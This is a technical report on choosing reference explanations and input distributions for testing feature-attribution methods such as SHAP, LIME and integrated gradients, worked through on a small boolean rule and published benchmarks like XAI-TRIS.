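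Hiding words can change how a model treats the words that remain. For example, a model that scores only a beer's smell returns −0.3 for "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", which is the value of "peculiar". Its rule attaches each sentiment word to the nearest aspect, so when the calculation hides "Tastes", the model attaches "horrible" to the smell. "Tastes" therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the score for "peculiar". This value accurately describes how the model treats reviews with hidden words, but poorly describes how it treated the full review. Minimal sufficient sets can have the same problem. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that scores taste and a review that uses "amazing" once about the taste and once about the smell. Either occurrence forms a sufficient set with "Tastes", because hiding one lets the other take its place. Shapley values do better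 here, giving 0.42 to the occurrence about taste and 0.08 to the one about smell.

Asking people does not settle which reference is correct. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, reported a user study on the function max(x₁, x₂, x₃) with the inputs 5, 4 and 0. All the participants divided the output of 5 into 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues object that the paper does not give the number of participants or their instructions. The task was also presented as a story about three people earning money together, so participants would be expected to give answers that match Shapley values, which come from a theory of sharing gains fairly.

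They advise anyone who proposes or tests a method to state which explanation it aims for. They point to earlier comparisons on synthetic data between Shapley-based methods and the selection methods L2X and INVASE, which look for sufficient sets. Those comparisons were fair because the two reference explanations happened to agree on the data sets used, but the published papers did not mention this. The same comparison would not have been fair on the running rule, where the two references differ for half the instances.

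### The claim that Shapley values mislead

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that Shapley values are wrong as a measure of feature importance. Their evidence is a small decision tree with four binary features. The tree outputs 1 for only three of the 16 instances, those where x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1.

When all four features are 0, the classifier outputs 0. Changing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone would change the output to 1, but changing x₁ alone would not. The only minimal sufficient set is {x₂, x₃, x₄}, so x₁ is irrelevant at this instance. The Shapley values are −0.12 for each of the three relevant features and 0.17 for x₁, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

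The score for x₁ is positive because x₁ = 0 is evidence for an output of 1, and the output could easily have been 1. An output of 1 is possible only if x₁ = 0, so revealing x₁ = 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. Revealing it also doubles the expected output when any one or two of the other features are already known, but no longer does so once all three are known. However, the tree makes four tests on the way to this output and reads x₁ in the process, so someone who takes the executed path as the reference would mark x₁ as correct.

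A defender might say that the positive sign warns the reader enough, since it shows x₁ pushing away from the actual output. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that x₁ plays no part in keeping the output at 0 or in changing it, whatever the sign. To find cases that this defence can't cover, they also computed exact Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets for all 65,534 non-constant rules with four binary features, at every instance, and counted how often the two disagree.

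| Disagreement at an instance | Share of rules with at least one such instance |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in absolute value | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one, and both have the same sign | 11.65% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% |

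These shares overstate how common the problem is, because a rule counts if even one of its 16 instances shows it. Based on their totals, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one at about 10% of instances and has the largest score of all at fewer than 2 in 1,000. The running rule shows the two mildest forms of the problem. B is irrelevant but scores −1/8 at the first worked instance, and S is relevant but scores 0 at the second.

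The disagreement also occurs in larger and less artificial rules. Huang and Marques-Silva's *Refutation* paper proves that rules with these faults exist for every number of features above two or three. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines decision trees that others had published. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one at 151 of 768 instances in a tree for medical diagnosis, and at 82 of 486 in a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. Huang and Marques-Silva also built decision diagrams from five public data sets, including the three Monk's problems, and found the fault at between 11.5% and 33.3% of the instances they checked.

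SHAP scores can be even worse for rules with numerical outputs. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses a tree with two binary features. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 or 3/2, depending on x₂. At the instance where both features are 1, x₁ guarantees the output whatever the value of x₂, yet x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/4. These scores depend on the outputs for x₁ = 0, which don't apply to this instance. If both of those outputs were 0, x₁ would score 1/2 and x₂ would score 0, although x₁ = 1 would be sufficient for the output of 1 in either case.

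### What the examples refute

One reply is that no one claimed the two measures would agree. Shapley values average a feature's influence over many altered instances, while a minimal sufficient set contains features whose values guarantee one output. Camburu and colleagues had drawn that distinction before the dispute began. On this view, x₁'s score in the four-feature tree is justified. Changing x₁ alone can't change the output at the instance itself, but it can once x₂ has changed to 1, and a measure of average influence should include that effect.

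Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection and answer it in two ways. First, they hold that a feature irrelevant at an instance should have no importance there, and that a relevant one should have some. Second, they consider adversarial examples, which are altered instances that change a model's output, and prove that a feature appears in some minimal adversarial example exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. They conclude that the irrelevant features don't matter for attacking the model either.

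The first answer assumes what it needs to show, that importance means sufficiency. The second adds less than it seems to. At the instance S = A = B = 1, for example, the minimal changes that alter the output are {A} and {S, B}, and the minimal sufficient sets are {S, A} and {A, B}. For any rule, every minimal change shares a feature with every minimal sufficient set, and by this duality the same features appear in both collections. This agreement follows from one definition of relevance, so it isn't independent evidence against another.

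Their examples refute the way later users often read the scores, as a list of reasons for the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of 0. This holds for a feature that the rule never uses, such as N, but not for one that has no influence at the instance in question, such as B when S = 1. Nor does a score of 0 show that a feature played no part. A doctor who took the largest score to be the reason for a diagnosis could be looking at a finding that could not have changed it. The examples do not show that a program computing the scores has made an error, because the scores still match the formula.

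There is little independent opinion on the dispute. *Shapley Revisited (2025)*, a paper mainly about explaining the answers to database queries, accepts that the SHAP score has theoretical drawbacks. It does not defend the original scores, and proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value that might address these drawbacks.

### Scores built from sufficient sets

If the problem comes from averaging outputs, one remedy is to combine the minimal sufficient sets instead. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations (2023)* does this to give each feature a score. It rules out the Shapley value for this purpose because the formula needs a value for every set of features, and the minimal sets alone don't provide one.

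Létoffé and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning 1 to every sufficient set of features, minimal or not, and 0 to every other set. They use these values in the Shapley formula in place of the expected outputs. The scores are never negative, and a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant at the instance. The scores also do not depend on the numbers assigned to the other outputs, so they work when the classes are names rather than numbers.

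For the running rule at S = 1, A = 1, B = 0, a set of features is sufficient only if it contains both S and A. In any ordering of the features, whichever of S and A comes later completes the set and gets all the credit. Each comes later in half of the orderings, so S and A score 1/2 each and B scores 0. At S = A = B = 1, a set is sufficient if it contains A and at least one of S and B, so A scores 2/3, and S and B score 1/6 each.

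The corrected scores no longer conflict with the minimal sufficient sets, because they are defined by those sets, but they still conflict with the executed path. At the second instance, they give S and B equal credit, although the rule reads only S. Averaged over all 16 instances, S, A and B each score 1/3, so the selector S no longer ranks last, but its score doesn't distinguish it from A and B.

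A milder correction keeps the averages but replaces the model's output with 1 wherever it matches the output for the instance being explained, and with 0 elsewhere. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small trees with more than two classes. The ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 instances per tree, and the modified version never did. For a rule with two outputs, however, the replacement can change only the sign of the scores, so B's score in the running example would still have an absolute value of 1/8.

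The full correction is harder to compute than ordinary Shapley values, although it is easy to compute from a truth table, which is all a small test needs. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard for some families of logic circuits whose exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a program called nuSHAP that estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of instances, so a set can pass as sufficient because the sample happens to contain no counterexample. The guarantee about irrelevant features therefore holds for the sample but may not hold for the model.

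One comparison of the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP covered 11 data sets. It used a measure of overlap that runs from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris data, 0.70 for a tree on mux6 (a larger relative of the running rule, in which two selectors choose among four features), and 0.00 for an image network on handwritten digits. The choice of definition therefore changes the answer in practice. The comparison can't establish which ranking is better, because it has no reference apart from the two definitions.

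### Matching the reference to the method

No reference is correct for every method, so the tester has to choose one based on what the method claims to compute. This has to come from the method's formula or training objective, because words such as "importance" and "contribution" are compatible with all four references. The table lists the usual matches and the answer each implies at S = A = B = 1.

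| What the method claims to report | Reference | Correct answer at S = A = B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The features that the model read | Executed path | {S, A}, if the model tests S first |
| The effect of changing one feature alone | Pivotal features | {A} |
| A small set of features that fixes the output | Any minimal sufficient set | {S, A} or {A, B} |
| A small change that would alter the output | Any minimal set of changes | {A} or {S, B} |
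| A feature's average effect on the expected output | Shapley values | S 0, A 3/8, B 1/8 |
| A feature's share in making the output certain | Corrected scores | S 1/6, A 2/3, B 1/6 |

The tester can then fix the reference in five steps.

1. Identify the claim and pick the row. Rule explanations and most instance-wise selection methods belong with minimal sufficient sets, and SHAP belongs with Shapley values. The executed path suits a method only if it claims to follow the model's computation, and only if the tester knows that the model performs the tests in the stated order.

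2. Copy the way the method hides features. The Shapley values above let hidden features vary at random. Some versions set them to a fixed baseline instead. With a baseline of 0 for every feature, the correct values at S = A = B = 1 become 0 for S and 1/2 each for A and B. B rises from 1/8 because hiding S now means setting it to 0, which brings B into use. A test that used one convention to mark a method built on the other would record an error where there is none.

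3. Compute the reference exactly, from the truth table, without using the method under test. Marques-Silva and Huang report that the SHAP tool's estimates had little or no correlation with exact Shapley values in their earlier experiments. A tester who used such estimates as the answer key could not detect that kind of fault.

4. List every correct answer. A selection method that returns {A, B} at S = A = B = 1 has found a minimal sufficient set, and a key that contains only {S, A} would mark it wrong. How much credit to give for a partly correct set is a question for scoring.

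5. Include instances at which the references differ. If a method returns {S, A} when A = 1 and B = 0, the tester can't tell whether it found the path, the pivotal features or the sufficient set. The instances where A and B agree can separate them.

Some methods fit none of the rows. For LIME, the tester can fit the linear model to all 16 instances with LIME's own weights and use its coefficients. If the weights were all equal, the coefficients at every instance would be 0 for S and 1/2 in absolute value for A and B, so a linear model can miss the relevance of S. Integrated gradients depends on the model's behaviour between 0 and 1, which the truth table does not determine. Two networks with the same 16 outputs can have different integrated gradients, so the tester has to compute the reference from the particular network. If that isn't possible, the tester can check a weaker requirement, such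 as a score of 0 for N when the network ignores N altogether.

A matched reference tests whether a method does what it is claimed to do, but not whether people will understand the result. If users will read a Shapley-based tool's scores as reasons for the output, the tester should also compare the highest-scoring features with the minimal sufficient sets and report that comparison separately. A tool that returned exact Shapley values would match its reference on every instance. It would still fail the comparison with minimal sufficient sets on Marques-Silva and Huang's instance, where x₁ would get the highest score even though it belongs to none of those sets.

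## Choosing the inputs

Once the rule and the reference explanations are fixed, the tester still has to decide how often each instance occurs. This choice can change the result of a test because it determines which instances the methods explain and which values many methods substitute for hidden features. If the tester trains a model, the choice also affects what the model learns, but the first two effects occur even when the model computes the rule perfectly.

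### When one branch is rare

Suppose S = 1 in 90% of instances, while A and B are still independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Permutation importance is a global score that measures how much a model's error rises when the tester shuffles one feature's values among the instances. A model that computes the running rule starts with no errors, so each feature's score is the model's error after shuffling that feature.

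- Shuffling A can matter only when S = 1, and it changes A's value half the time, so A scores 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45.
- Shuffling B can matter only when S = 0, so B scores 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05.
- Shuffling S changes its value with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The output then changes only if A and B differ, which happens half the time, so S scores 0.09.

With balanced inputs, all three features score 0.25. Making S = 0 rare reduced S's score to a fifth of A's, because shuffling a column that is mostly 1s usually replaces a 1 with another 1. The rule still uses S for every instance, and flipping S would still change the output for half of them. If S = 1 with probability p, the scores are p/2 for A, (1 − p)/2 for B and p(1 − p) for S. At p = 0.99, S scores less than 0.01.

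For each feature, these numbers correctly measure how much accuracy the model loses without the right value. They would mislead only a reader who took them as a ranking of how often the rule reads each feature.

Shapley values for single decisions also change. The table compares two instances, each with an output of 1.

| Instance | S = 1 in 50% of instances | S = 1 in 90% of instances |
|---|---|---|
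| S = 1, A = 1, B = 0 | S 0.25, A 0.375, B −0.125 | S 0.05, A 0.475, B −0.025 |
| S = 0, A = 0, B = 1 | S 0.25, A −0.125, B 0.375 | S 0.45, A −0.225, B 0.275 |

A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between an output and the average output, so S gets little credit when it has its usual value and a lot when it has its rare one. The executed path, the pivotal features and the minimal sufficient sets are the same in both columns. A tester who uses Shapley values as the reference therefore has to recompute them for every input distribution.

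Imbalance can also inflate the score of a method that gives the same answer for every instance. For example, always answering {S, A} gets 75% of feature judgments right when S = 1 in half the instances, but 95% when S = 1 in 90% of them. Scoring the two branches separately reveals the problem, because this answer gets 100% where S = 1 and 50% where S = 0.

### When two features always agree

If S is balanced again but B always equals A, the permutation importance of S is exactly 0. S is pivotal only where A and B differ, so it is not pivotal for any instance in the data, although the rule still uses it.

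S's importance falls gradually as A and B agree more often. If they agree with probability q, S is pivotal in a fraction 1 − q of instances, and its permutation importance is (1 − q)/2. At q = 0.9, S affects the output in about 100 of 1,000 sampled instances. If A and B always agree, S never affects the output, and a model trained on the data could copy A and never use S.

Perfect agreement between A and B also makes "pivotal" ambiguous. At S = 1, A = 1, B = 1, changing A alone changes the rule's output but produces an instance that never occurs. If the tester allows only changes that lead to instances in the data, neither A nor B is ever pivotal, since neither can change without the other. No feature would then be pivotal anywhere, although the output is 1 half the time. The tester has to say whether the reference covers all 16 instances or only those that can occur.

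### What to put in place of a hidden feature

Shapley values raise the same problem in another form, because the calculation needs the expected output when some features are unknown. There are two common ways to define it. The marginal approach keeps the known features fixed and draws the others from the data as if they had nothing to do with the known ones. The conditional approach draws them only from instances that match the known features. In symbols, with K the known features and R the rest:

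- marginal: v(K) = E[f(x_K, X_R)]
- conditional: v(K) = E[f(X) | X_K = x_K]

The marginal and conditional approaches give the same scores when the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example with correlated features in which the scores differ. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two binary features always have the same value. Under the marginal approach, x₂ scores 0. Under the conditional approach, it scores x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when both features are 1, because learning x₂ reveals x₁.

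The running rule behaves in the same way if N always equals A. The rule never uses N, but N now carries all of A's information. At S = 1, A = 1, B = 0, N = 1, the two approaches give these scores:

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1/4 | 7/24 |
| A | 3/8 | 1/6 |
| B | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| N | 0 | 1/6 |

The conditional approach gives A and N equal scores, because either one is as informative as the other.

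If B always equals A instead, then at S = A = B = 1 the marginal scores stay at 3/8 for A and 1/8 for B, while the conditional scores are 1/4 each. Both approaches give S a score of 0 at every instance that occurs. The marginal scores of A and B still depend on S, since A's score is larger in magnitude than B's when S = 1 and smaller when S = 0.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compares four ways of filling in hidden features, using two imaginary models that recommend job applicants to a moving company. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. One model recommends every man. The other recommends only men who lift well. The table shows the scores for a man who lifts well.

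| Source of the hidden values | Model that recommends all men | Model that recommends men who lift well |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who match the known features (conditional) | Male 0.05, lifting 0.05 | Male 0.028, lifting 0.472 |
| All applicants (marginal) | Male 0.10, lifting 0 | Male 0.05, lifting 0.45 |
| All applicants, with each feature drawn separately | Male 0.10, lifting 0 | Male 0.075, lifting 0.475 |
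| All combinations, equally likely | Male 0.50, lifting 0 | Male 0.375, lifting 0.375 |

The first model ignores lifting, and only the conditional approach gives it credit. The second model treats its two features symmetrically, yet three of the four approaches give lifting far more credit than being male. Since 90% of applicants are men, being male is the usual value and gets little credit, just as S = 1 did above. Drawing all combinations equally often removes the asymmetry, but Merrick and Taly warn that with realistic data it can produce so many odd inputs that they mask the behaviour of interest.

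#### The case for marginal averaging

Janzing and colleagues argue that explaining a model is a causal problem. The inputs cause the model's output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so an explanation should measure what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a given value and leaves the others alone. The marginal formula computes this. The conditional formula also changes the assumed distribution of the other inputs, and so gives one feature credit for another's effect.

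Even imperfect correlation causes this leak. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) considers a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ. If the model ignores x₁ and multiplies x₂ by β, the conditional approach gives x₁ a score of ρβx₁/2. He also shows that conditional Shapley values for two features are the average of the values under two causal assumptions, one in which x₁ influences x₂ and one in which x₂ influences x₁. He concludes that the approach wrongly treats correlation as causation. This objection is strong if the scores are meant to describe causes, but weaker if they are meant to describe how much each value reveals about the output.

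The conditional approach has practical problems too. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider an instance in which every feature value is unique in the data. Any one value then identifies the whole instance, so all the features get equal scores whatever the model does. They also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional approach gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

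#### The case for conditional averaging

The main complaint about the marginal approach is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as Rozenfeld's example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) makes the related point that the substituted values must come from the model's training distribution.

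This complaint is weaker for a test with a known rule than for a trained model. The running rule gives a definite output for all 16 instances, including those that never occur. A network trained only on instances where A and B agree might give any output where they differ.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the marginal approach is appropriate. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the biology and uses the model only as a tool.

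They tested both cases. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values one at a time. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This result is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the change in the score when that feature is set to its average.

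In the second, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of them plus noise. The conditional ranking found more of the 40. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, so spreading credit across the group helped recover the true genes. They also found that training the model with a different penalty had the same spreading effect, which suggests that researchers can sometimes change the model instead of the explanation.

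Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and the conditional approach still gave that feature credit. They see this as a possible way to detect a model that relies on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates. Sundararajan and Najmi, however, see a danger that such credit would lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a feature that is not among its inputs.

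A third approach, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), counts both a feature's direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effects through other features. It requires knowing which features cause which. N would get some credit if the tester made A by copying N, but none if the tester made N by copying A.

The dispute is still open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional approach as standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. The marginal approach fits better for testing faithfulness to a known rule, because it gives 0 to a feature that the rule never uses. But a method that claims to compute conditional values should be compared with conditional reference values, which the tester can calculate exactly because the distribution is known.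 The tester should check the method's code as well as its paper. Janzing and colleagues point out that the original SHAP paper defines its scores conditionally but approximates them with marginal averages.

### Redundant features

When N copies A, N is irrelevant to the rule but predicts the label as well as A does. John and colleagues describe this situation using two degrees of relevance. Let Y be the label, X a feature and R all the other features.

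- X is strongly relevant if P(Y | X, R) differs from P(Y | R) for some combination of values that can occur. Removing X then loses information that no other feature can replace.
- X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but P(Y | X, R′) differs from P(Y | R′) for some subset R′ of the other features. X then adds information only when certain other features are missing.
- X is irrelevant if it is neither.

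With independent, balanced inputs, S, A and B are strongly relevant and N is irrelevant, which matches the pivotal counts. If N copies A, S and B are still strongly relevant, but A and N become weakly relevant. If B copies A, A and B are weakly relevant and S is irrelevant, although the rule uses S on every input. These definitions describe the relation between the features and the label, so they cannot show which of two identical columns a model uses.

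The ANDOR data set puts this to the test. Kamalov, Sulieman and Cherukuri (2022), in *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection*, use the rule (X1 AND X2) OR (X3 AND X4), the same form that John and colleagues had used. Each data set has 100 features:

- the four in the rule
- four redundant features, each the negation of one of those four
- two that match the label 70% of the time but play no part in the rule
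- 90 random ones

They generated ten versions with 50 instances each and ten with 20, and ran four feature selection algorithms.

With 50 instances, the algorithms separated the relevant features from the random ones fairly well, but not from their own negations. Recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly fits a linear model and drops the feature with the smallest coefficient, was the least stable. Six of the eight relevant and redundant features had a median rank in its top ten, but only one, a negation, was in the top four. An algorithm based on randomised decision trees did best. It also ranked the four relevant features above the two that match the label 70% of the time, but could not reliably separate the relevant features from their negations. With 20 instances, some random features scored higher than relevant ones.

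Counting the confusion with negations as a failure would be harsh. If X5 is the negation of X1, replacing X1 with "not X5" gives a rule with the same output on every row, so the data can't show which version produced the labels. An explanation method differs because it has access to a model, and a tester can change X1 while holding X5 fixed to see which one the model uses.

A trained model may use two features even when the rule uses only one. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated 24 data sets from two rules by varying the correlation between two features and the amount of label noise. One rule, NOT, uses only X1. Without label noise, a single decision tree and a random forest (a collection of trees trained on varied samples) were both 100% accurate on it. The tree's built-in importance score for X2 was 0 at every correlation,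 while the forest's was 0.16 with no correlation, 0.39 at a correlation of 0.9, and 0.51 at 1.

For this rule, Ayad and colleagues set the reference importance of X2 equal to its correlation with X1. This reference describes the data rather than the tree, so an explanation would count as wrong if it correctly reported that the single tree ignores X2.

### Suppressors

A redundant feature predicts the label but a model may not use it, whereas a good model uses a suppressor even though it does not predict the label on its own. For example, suppose a signal and a noise term are each +1 or −1, independently of each other, and the label is the sign of the signal. If the model's inputs are x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, then x₂ is the suppressor.

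The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. The input x₂ is useless alone, because it is +1 for half the positive labels and half the negative ones. A model with only x₁ can be right at most 75% of the time, because x₁ is 0 half the time and doesn't help predict the label in those cases. Adding x₂ raises this to 100%, so x₂ is strongly relevant in the terms above.

For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by its value minus its average. Here, this is x₁ for the first feature and −x₂ for the second. The table shows the two instances with a positive label.

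| Signal and noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | x₁ 2, x₂ −1 | x₁ 1, x₂ 0 |
| +1 and −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | x₁ 0, x₂ 1 | x₁ 1/2, x₂ 1/2 |

In the second row, the marginal approach gives all the credit to the suppressor, which has no link with the label. If the noise were ten times larger, the suppressor's score would also be ten times larger, but the output would still be 1. The conditional approach gives the suppressor a smaller but nonzero score, because x₁ = 0 is ambiguous until x₂ is known.

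#### XAI-TRIS

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is the largest test of this problem among the works discussed here. Its data are grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris. The task has four versions.

- Linear: a T near the top left means one class, and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- Multiplicative: the shapes are the same, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
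- Rigid: the shapes also move and rotate.
- XOR: both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

Each version comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs. That makes 12 data sets of 40,000 images each. Smoothing creates suppressors. Pixels just outside a shape share noise with pixels inside it, so a model can use the outer pixels to estimate the noise and subtract it. The reference explanation contains only the pixels of the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative versions, it covers both locations, because an empty location is as informative as a filled one.

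Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on the linear task and two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, on all four tasks. They set the strength of the shapes so that average test accuracy was at least 80%. They then ran 16 explanation methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP, along with four controls that ignore the model: two edge detectors, random scores, and the image itself. They measured the share of the total score that fell on the correct pixels, and how far the scores would have to move across the image to match the reference.

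No method was best in every setting. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all of them on the rigid and XOR tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear task but poorly when the shapes moved. Models with similar accuracy could produce very different explanations.

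Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each background, which complicates the comparison between backgrounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength was 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise in the rigid task, and 0.64 and 0.04 in the multiplicative task. Only the XOR task used the same strength, 0.1, for both. Weaker shapes might account for part of the drop.

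*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses these images, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions, to evaluate a method meant to reduce the credit given to suppressors.

#### Should a suppressor get any credit?

Clark and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or linked to it by construction. They think users often expect this. A doctor who sees a highlighted region may conclude that it has something to do with the disease, and would be wrong if the model used it only to correct for lighting. They also argue that the usual faithfulness checks cannot establish whether an explanation meets this requirement, because those checks can assign high importance to suppressors.

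The opposing view is that the model does use the suppressor, so an explanation of the model should report it. In the example above, if the sensor for x₂ broke and always read 0, the model would output 0 for half the instances and could no longer classify them. A developer who had seen a score of 0 for x₂ would have had no warning.

The association criterion also needs care with ordinary rules. With balanced inputs, S alone has no association with the output of the running rule, and the same holds for each shape in the XOR images. S and the shapes still count as important under the phrase "by construction", but the suppressor x₂ is also part of the construction of x₁, so it is not obvious why the phrase should exclude it.

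Since this report defines a correct explanation as one that is faithful to the model, an explanation should assign relevance to a suppressor that the model uses. XAI-TRIS tests instead whether a method finds the features related to the label. A method may score low on that test because it misrepresented the model, or because it correctly showed that the model uses background pixels. Clark and colleagues did not measure how much their networks relied on those pixels, so their results cannot distinguish these causes. With a two-feature model such as x₁ − x₂, the tester knows exactly how much the model relies on each feature.

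### Adding one complication at a time

A sensible plan is to start with the simplest inputs and change one thing at a time while keeping the model fixed. Any change in the explanations must then come from the inputs or from random variation in the method.

1. Use all 16 instances of the running rule equally often. The marginal and conditional approaches agree here, so a method that fails has no disputed definition to blame.
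2. Make S = 1 in 70% and then 90% of instances, with the features still independent. Recompute any Shapley reference, and draw at least 1,000 instances so that the rare branch has about 100.
3. Return S to 50% and let A and B agree in 75%, then 90%, then 100% of instances. Up to 90%, the sample still contains instances where S matters. At 100%, state whether the reference covers instances that never occur.
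4. Make A and B independent again and turn N into a copy of A. Decide in advance whether credit for N counts as an error: it does under a marginal reference, but not under a conditional one.
5. Test a suppressor last, on a separate model such as x₁ − x₂, because the rule has to change and because researchers disagree about the correct answer.

The complications can be combined once each has been tested alone. Before then, a method that fails on data with imbalance, copies and suppressors together could have trouble with any of them. With separate tests, a method that passes the first step and fails the third has trouble with correlation.

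## Making a model that follows the rule

The tester needs a model for the methods to explain. This can be the rule's own code, a hand-built network (a neural network whose weights the tester sets so that it computes the rule exactly), or a network trained on data labelled using the rule.

| Model | Methods it can test | What the tester knows | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's code | Those that need only outputs, such as LIME, sampled Shapley values, rule explanations and counterfactuals | Every output and the order of the tests | Whether a method that works here also works on a network |
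| Hand-built network | The same, plus gradient methods | Every output and every weight | Whether the weights resemble those that training produces |
| Trained network | The same, plus gradient methods | Only what the tester has checked | Whether it follows the rule, and by what steps |

### Explaining the rule's own code

The rule in the running example takes one line of code and needs no training. The tester knows which path the code executes because the code fixes the order in which it checks the conditions.

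Gradient methods make an easily missed error on such code. Suppose the code accepts values between 0 and 1 and treats S as 1 when S is at least 0.5. When S = 1, the code returns A, and the derivative of A with respect to S is 0, so these methods never assign S any relevance.

Integrated gradients illustrates the loss. Along the path from all zeros to S = 1, A = 1, B = 0, the code returns B for the first half, so the output stays at 0. At the midpoint the code switches to A, and the output jumps to 0.5, then climbs to 1. The method gives A a score of 1/2 for the climb but leaves out the jump, because it integrates only derivatives. The scores add up to 1/2 although the output rose by 1, and the missing half belongs to S. Integrated gradients is meant for functions without jumps, so this result counts against the choice of model, not the method.

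Decision trees have the same strengths and limitation. Riccardo Guidotti proposed generators of transparent classifiers in 2021, and the Python library teex includes versions of them. teex's *Generating data with available g.t. decision rule explanations* ("g.t." stands for ground truth) describes the version for rules, which fits a decision tree and uses the tree's path for an instance as the reference explanation. In one example with three features, the tree assigns class 0 because c is above 0.111, a is above −0.015, and b is between 0.901 and 2.31. Like any executed path, this one may not be minimal.

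Another of Guidotti's generators, Seneca-RC, produces reference scores. As Akhavan Rahnama describes it, Seneca-RC builds a polynomial, which may include sines and cosines, and uses it to label data. For each instance, it finds the nearest point on the tested model's decision boundary and takes the polynomial's derivatives there as the correct importance scores. If the polynomial is linear, its derivatives are constant, so every instance gets the same reference scores.

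According to the teex documentation, the rule generator was originally meant to produce classifiers, not data, although the library returns a data set with labels and explanations. If the tester explains the generated tree itself, bad training can't cause an explanation to depart from the tree's path. It can if the tester instead explains a new model trained on the tree's labels.

### When the trained network follows a different rule

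Suppose S = 1 in 90% of instances, and training produces a network that outputs A. The network is right whenever S = 1, and also in the half of the remaining instances where A and B agree. Its accuracy is therefore 95%, although it ignores S and B.

The correct explanation of this network is {A} at every instance. When scored against the rule's executed path, {A} gets 75% of feature judgments right in the common branch and 25% in the rare one, or 70% overall. {S, A} is wrong for this network at every instance, yet it gets the 95% calculated earlier and so ranks above the correct explanation.

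The earlier bird example had the same problem of misplaced blame. Akhavan Rahnama argues that this problem affects four of the five usual ways of evaluating explanations of single decisions.

- Robustness checks, such as deleting pixels, depend on how the model treats altered instances.
- Randomisation checks scramble a network's weights and expect the explanation to change, but the scrambled network may still make meaningful predictions.
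- Studies with people depend on what the participants already know and on whether the model reasons as they do.
- Synthetic data come with known importance scores, but it is hard to prove that the trained model adopted them.

He exempts only references taken directly from an interpretable model. In a logistic regression, for example, the log odds are a sum of terms, each a weight multiplied by a feature value, and those terms can serve as the reference. He also gives two drawbacks of this approach: the tester has to define the reference separately for each type of model, and success on simple models may not carry over to the black boxes the methods were designed for.

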